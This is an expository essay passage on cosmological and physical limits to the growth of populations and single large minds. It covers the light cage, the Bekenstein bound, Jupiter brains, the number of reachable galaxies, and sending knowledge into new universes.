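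The example is idealized in several ways. Most stars in our galaxy lie in a disc about a thousand light years thick, so a large sphere would contain fewer stars than the formula gives, and the population would run out of them after about 2,600 years. If ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, it would run out after about 1,600 years. The example also assumes one system per star, which is far too few if a solar system has room for 10⁴⁰ minds. Even with that much room around every star, the population would run out of space in less than 17,000 years. Errors in the assumptions about room make little difference, because a population that doubles every century needs only 332 years to fill ten times as much space.

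Colin McInnes called the limit a "light cage" in 2002. He assumed that the population always fills its sphere at the same density, so the sphere has to grow as fast as the population does. If its volume grows by 1 percent a year, its radius grows by a third of a percent, which at 300 light years is one light year per year. Beyond this radius, the settlers would have to travel faster than light. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), a population that starts with a sphere the size of the Earth reaches the light cage after 8,000 years. If ships travelled at one percent of the speed of light, the cage would be only 3 light years in radius, but the population would reach it only about 1,400 years sooner.

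Slower growth allows a population to spread farther before it reaches this limit. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) applies the same reasoning to humans and finds that they would reach the limit at about 230 light years if their population grew by 1.23 percent a year, and at about 330 light years if it grew by 0.87 percent. Growth in energy use reaches the same limit, which *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls the "Asimov Limit" and places after the point at which a civilization uses the Sun's entire output.

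Growth does not have to stop when the population can no longer double at a fixed rate. In an infinite universe that did not expand, with stars everywhere, the population could keep growing as the cube of the elapsed time. After a million years, the next doubling would take 260,000 years and later ones would take longer, but the population would still pass every finite level.

### One mind that keeps growing

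The same matter could instead go into a single mind that keeps getting larger. Its memory would still be limited by the Bekenstein bound, which is proportional to its mass times its radius. In a system with limited energy that is confined to a region, the positions and motions of the parts have a limited range. Quantum uncertainty also makes states that are too similar impossible to tell apart, so the number of distinguishable states is finite. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculates that a hydrogen atom could hold at most about 4 million bits. Practical designs hold far less. The molecular memory he considers needs about ten atoms per bit.

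A mind cannot pack unlimited mass into a small space, as the bound seems to favour, because too much mass in one place becomes a black hole, and nothing inside could send a signal out. To avoid this, a mind that does not rotate must have a radius of more than 2GM/*c*², or about 3 kilometres for each solar mass. Doubling its mass doubles its minimum radius and makes its minimum volume eight times as large, so its maximum average density falls to a quarter. A mind with the mass of a trillion Suns would have to be more than 0.6 light years across, with an average density less than 1/60,000 that of air.

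Since mass and radius both double, the maximum memory rises fourfold, in proportion to the mind's surface area. The volume rises eightfold, so a larger mind can also hold less information per cubic metre. Davies's *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe* describes a general version of this rule, the holographic principle, in which a region's surface area limits how much information it can contain.

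Ordinary materials collapse under their own weight at masses far too small to form a black hole. Sandberg estimates that a solid diamond sphere would do so if its radius exceeded about 9,760 kilometres, somewhat more than the Earth's. At half the density, the sphere could have twice the radius and four times the mass.

A wider mind also takes longer to send signals from one part to another. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the longest delay across a sphere of radius R as 2R/*c*. To judge how much a delay matters, Sandberg divides it by the time that one processing step takes. In a human brain the ratio is about 1, since a signal crosses it in roughly the time a neuron needs to fire and recover. He works out the ratio for several "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet or larger, including these two:

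| | Zeus | Uranos |
|---|---|---|
| Form | a nearly solid, diamond-like sphere, 9,000 km in radius | a swarm of computers around a star, as far out as the Earth is from the Sun |
| Memory | about 10⁴⁷ bits | about 10⁵² bits |
| Bits it can erase per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Typical signal delay | 0.04 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Delay in processing steps | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ |

While a signal crosses Zeus, each component can perform about 40 billion steps. Wiring is also a problem, because a larger sphere has more components and needs longer connections between them. The volume of the wiring therefore grows as R⁴, while the volume of the components grows only as R³. In Zeus, the connections fill almost the whole interior, and the components form an outer layer 1,350 metres thick.

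Sandberg's third design, Chronos, is much denser, with about 250,000 solar masses in a sphere 100 kilometres in radius. He relies on rapid rotation to keep it from collapsing. But by his own formula, an object that heavy becomes a black hole at a radius of about 740,000 kilometres. Even if the sphere's surface moved at almost the speed of light, it would have thousands of times too little spin to prevent this.

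Long delays do not necessarily break up a mind. Sandberg points out that low-level parts of the human brain do most of their work quickly and by themselves, while slower, higher-level parts step in when necessary. A larger mind could have more such levels, and the highest would be extremely slow.

In space that does not expand, a growing mind would always have time for thoughts that involve all of it. Suppose its edge moves outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. A signal can then cross the whole mind about 11 times between its thousandth and ten-thousandth years, another 11 times between its ten-thousandth and hundred-thousandth, and so on forever. Its memory and the total number of such thoughts could both grow without limit, although the thoughts would become more and more rare.

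A mind a hundred thousand light years wide would need at least a hundred thousand years for one thought involving all of it. Its parts would do nearly all their thinking separately, so it would be hard to distinguish from a population of minds that exchange messages.

### A finite number of galaxies

The expansion of the universe imposes a stricter limit. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that if dark energy is a cosmological constant, anyone starting today could only ever affect places that are now within 16.5 billion light years, because no signal sent today can reach anything farther away. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can see, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

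Even 10²³ stars allow only 76 doublings if each has one system, and 209 if each has 10⁴⁰. At one doubling per century, 209 doublings would take about 21,000 years, but ships travelling at almost the speed of light would need some 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99 percent. Ships limited to a tenth of that speed could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. The population's growth would therefore slow enormously and then end.

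There is little need to hurry. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, but even a million-year delay loses only 0.02 percent of the galaxies now within reach. Ord points out that a delay is worthwhile if it makes the ships even slightly faster or safer.

A single mind can use fewer galaxies than a population, because it has to get matter or answers back from them. Ships and signals can make a round trip only within half the distance a population can reach, a region with about 2 billion galaxies. The mind also can't spread out for ever, because any part that drifted across the event horizon could never come back. Ord notes that this would rule out any plan for endless life that needs an ever larger structure, as Dyson's does. The horizon may also limit the mind's memory to about 10¹²² bits, and its total processing to about 10¹²⁰ if it erases information.

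If dark energy weakens but the expansion keeps accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. Ord puts the dividing line at a pressure-to-density ratio *w* of −1/3 for dark energy. If *w* stayed between −1/3 and 0, ships could keep reaching new galaxies forever.

Ord gives two reasons why even this might not provide unlimited resources. Most matter may have decayed by the time the ships arrive, leaving only scattered particles that take more energy to collect than they supply. And in a large enough universe, other civilizations, however rare, would eventually surround ours with their territories. Infinitely many civilizations would then divide an infinite universe into finite shares. Each could in theory have an infinite share, by the method that makes room for new guests in Hilbert's Hotel. But this would require numbering the galaxies from an agreed starting point, and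 Ord doubts that civilizations could arrange this when they can communicate only at a finite speed.

### When separated groups are still one population

Gravity binds our galaxy to 54 others in the Local Group. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried every other group so far away that not even light can cross the gap. Descendants of the first mind may then be living in billions of galaxies, but each group of galaxies will be cut off from the others for ever.

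Whether the separated minds still form one population depends on how "population" is defined. If common descent is enough, they do, and their numbers barely change when contact ends. If members must be able to influence each other, the population that includes our group shrinks by a factor of about a billion, even though nobody has died. Nobody could count the larger population after contact ends, because no observer would ever receive all the results.

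Contact between groups matters more for the growth of intelligence than descent does. While the groups are in contact, a discovery in one can help the others. Ord estimates that neighbouring groups can exchange messages hundreds of times before they separate. After that, each group has to make every discovery itself, so a billion isolated groups may spend most of their time solving the same problems. Together they perform a billion times as many operations as one group, but their most capable mind may be hardly better than if there were only one group.

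Separation also has an advantage, because a disaster can no longer spread from one group to another. But if dark energy is constant, no group can grow for ever, because each has a finite amount of matter and the sky around it stops getting colder.

### An infinite number of civilizations

New universes might provide more room. Many cosmologists think ours began with inflation, a period of extremely fast expansion driven by the energy of a field. When the field loses this energy, inflation stops and the energy turns into hot particles, which we call the Big Bang. But quantum fluctuations keep the field's energy high in some places, and these expand so fast that, in most models, the inflating volume grows faster than it decays. Inflation then always continues somewhere, which is called eternal inflation, and it keeps producing separate regions like ours, each with its own Big Bang.

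Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues explain in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* that each region contains infinitely many galaxies. If intelligent life arises in a fixed share of them, the number of civilizations is already infinite, and doubling it would leave it infinite, like the number of guests in Hilbert's Hotel. Any claim about what most of these civilizations are like depends on the order in which they are counted. Guth's *Eternal inflation and its implications* reviews the same ambiguity in attempts to define probabilities in such a universe.

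An infinite number of civilizations does not imply that anything grows. As an article in Nautilus points out, whether infinitely many galaxies exist is a separate question from whether infinitely many are within reach of ours. In eternal inflation, the regions cannot normally communicate. To leave our region, a signal would have to go back through our Big Bang, which is in the past.

### Sending knowledge to a new universe

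Garriga and colleagues ask whether a dying civilization could at least pass on its knowledge. With a positive cosmological constant, small bubbles of new inflation should occasionally form in empty space through quantum tunnelling. Each would grow into new regions with new galaxies. A civilization could put a message into a very durable container, send it into space and hope that a bubble engulfs it.

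But black holes also form spontaneously in empty space, about e^(10¹²²) times as often as the bubbles. A black hole would almost certainly swallow the container first, so the civilization would need more than e^(10¹²²) containers to have a reasonable chance.

It might do better to make a universe itself, by crushing a small region of high-energy vacuum with the container at its centre. The result would look like an ordinary black hole from outside, but might contain a new inflating universe. The chance of this is roughly e^(−C/H²), where H is the new universe's rate of expansion in natural units and C is a constant of about 1. For one common type of inflation, H is about 10⁻⁷ and the chance is e^(−10¹⁴).

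A larger H improves the odds but leaves less room for the message, because faster expansion tears apart any container wider than about 1/H. Using the rule that surface area limits information, Garriga and colleagues find that the message can contain at most

I = 1/(12H²)

With H at 10⁻⁷, this is about 10¹³ bits, more than the human genome but less than all the books in the Library of Congress. Combining the two formulas gives a chance of success of about e^(−12CI), which falls exponentially as the message gets longer. A message the length of an ordinary book would need far more attempts than there are particles in the visible universe.

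Tunnelling would be unnecessary if a civilization could produce enough negative energy. Quantum theory allows small amounts for short times, but the known limits on negative energy seem to rule out the amount required. Physicists have proved these limits only for fields that do not interact, and the space between two metal plates appears to violate them, so Garriga and colleagues see some hope of producing enough. They also discuss a proposal that gravity has a maximum strength, in which case new universes would form inside black holes automatically. A civilization could then send a message by dropping it into a black hole. Krauss and Starkman mention other speculative ways of making a universe, such as wormholes (tunnels through space) and collisions between magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole).

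### A tree that grows while its knowledge does not

Suppose somebody solves these problems. If each civilization sends N messages on average, and each message has a chance *p* of reaching a civilization that can send messages of its own, then each civilization will have *p*N successors on average. When *p*N is greater than 1, there is some chance that the tree of civilizations never ends. If one message in a billion succeeds and every civilization sends two billion, the expected number of civilizations doubles with each generation. This population could double for ever, unlike one spreading through a single universe, because each new universe comes with its own space and matter.

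A population of minds that doubles for ever can still pass on only limited knowledge, because a message of at most I bits can take only about 2^I different forms. Garriga and colleagues argue that one of these messages must be best at getting its recipients to send further successful messages, and that it will eventually appear in every infinite tree of civilizations. The share of civilizations that receive any other message then falls towards zero. This message need not contain the most knowledge, since its success depends only on how well it spreads. They conclude that the accumulation of knowledge "will inevitably halt", and ask whether there would be any point in continuing the tree after that.

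A civilization could learn far more from studying its own universe than it inherited, but it could pass on only what fit into the container. Each line of descent would therefore resemble a computer that rewrites its fixed memory once per universe. Sandberg reports that Tipler made the same objection to escaping into new universes, arguing that life will eventually repeat itself if only a finite amount of information can get through.

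Sending many containers would solve the problem only if someone could bring them together again, but inflation would scatter them over vast distances. A wormhole that stayed open could carry one message after another, but Garriga and colleagues note that it would need a permanent supply of negative energy.

Messages could instead get longer from one generation to the next. If each new universe inflated half as fast as the one before, its container could hold four times as much, and the inherited knowledge could grow without bound. But if the civilizations had to rely on tunnelling, each halving of the inflation rate would also reduce the chance of success to its fourth power, for example from one in a thousand to one in a trillion. They would have to send so many more messages in each generation that they would soon run out of matter within reach.
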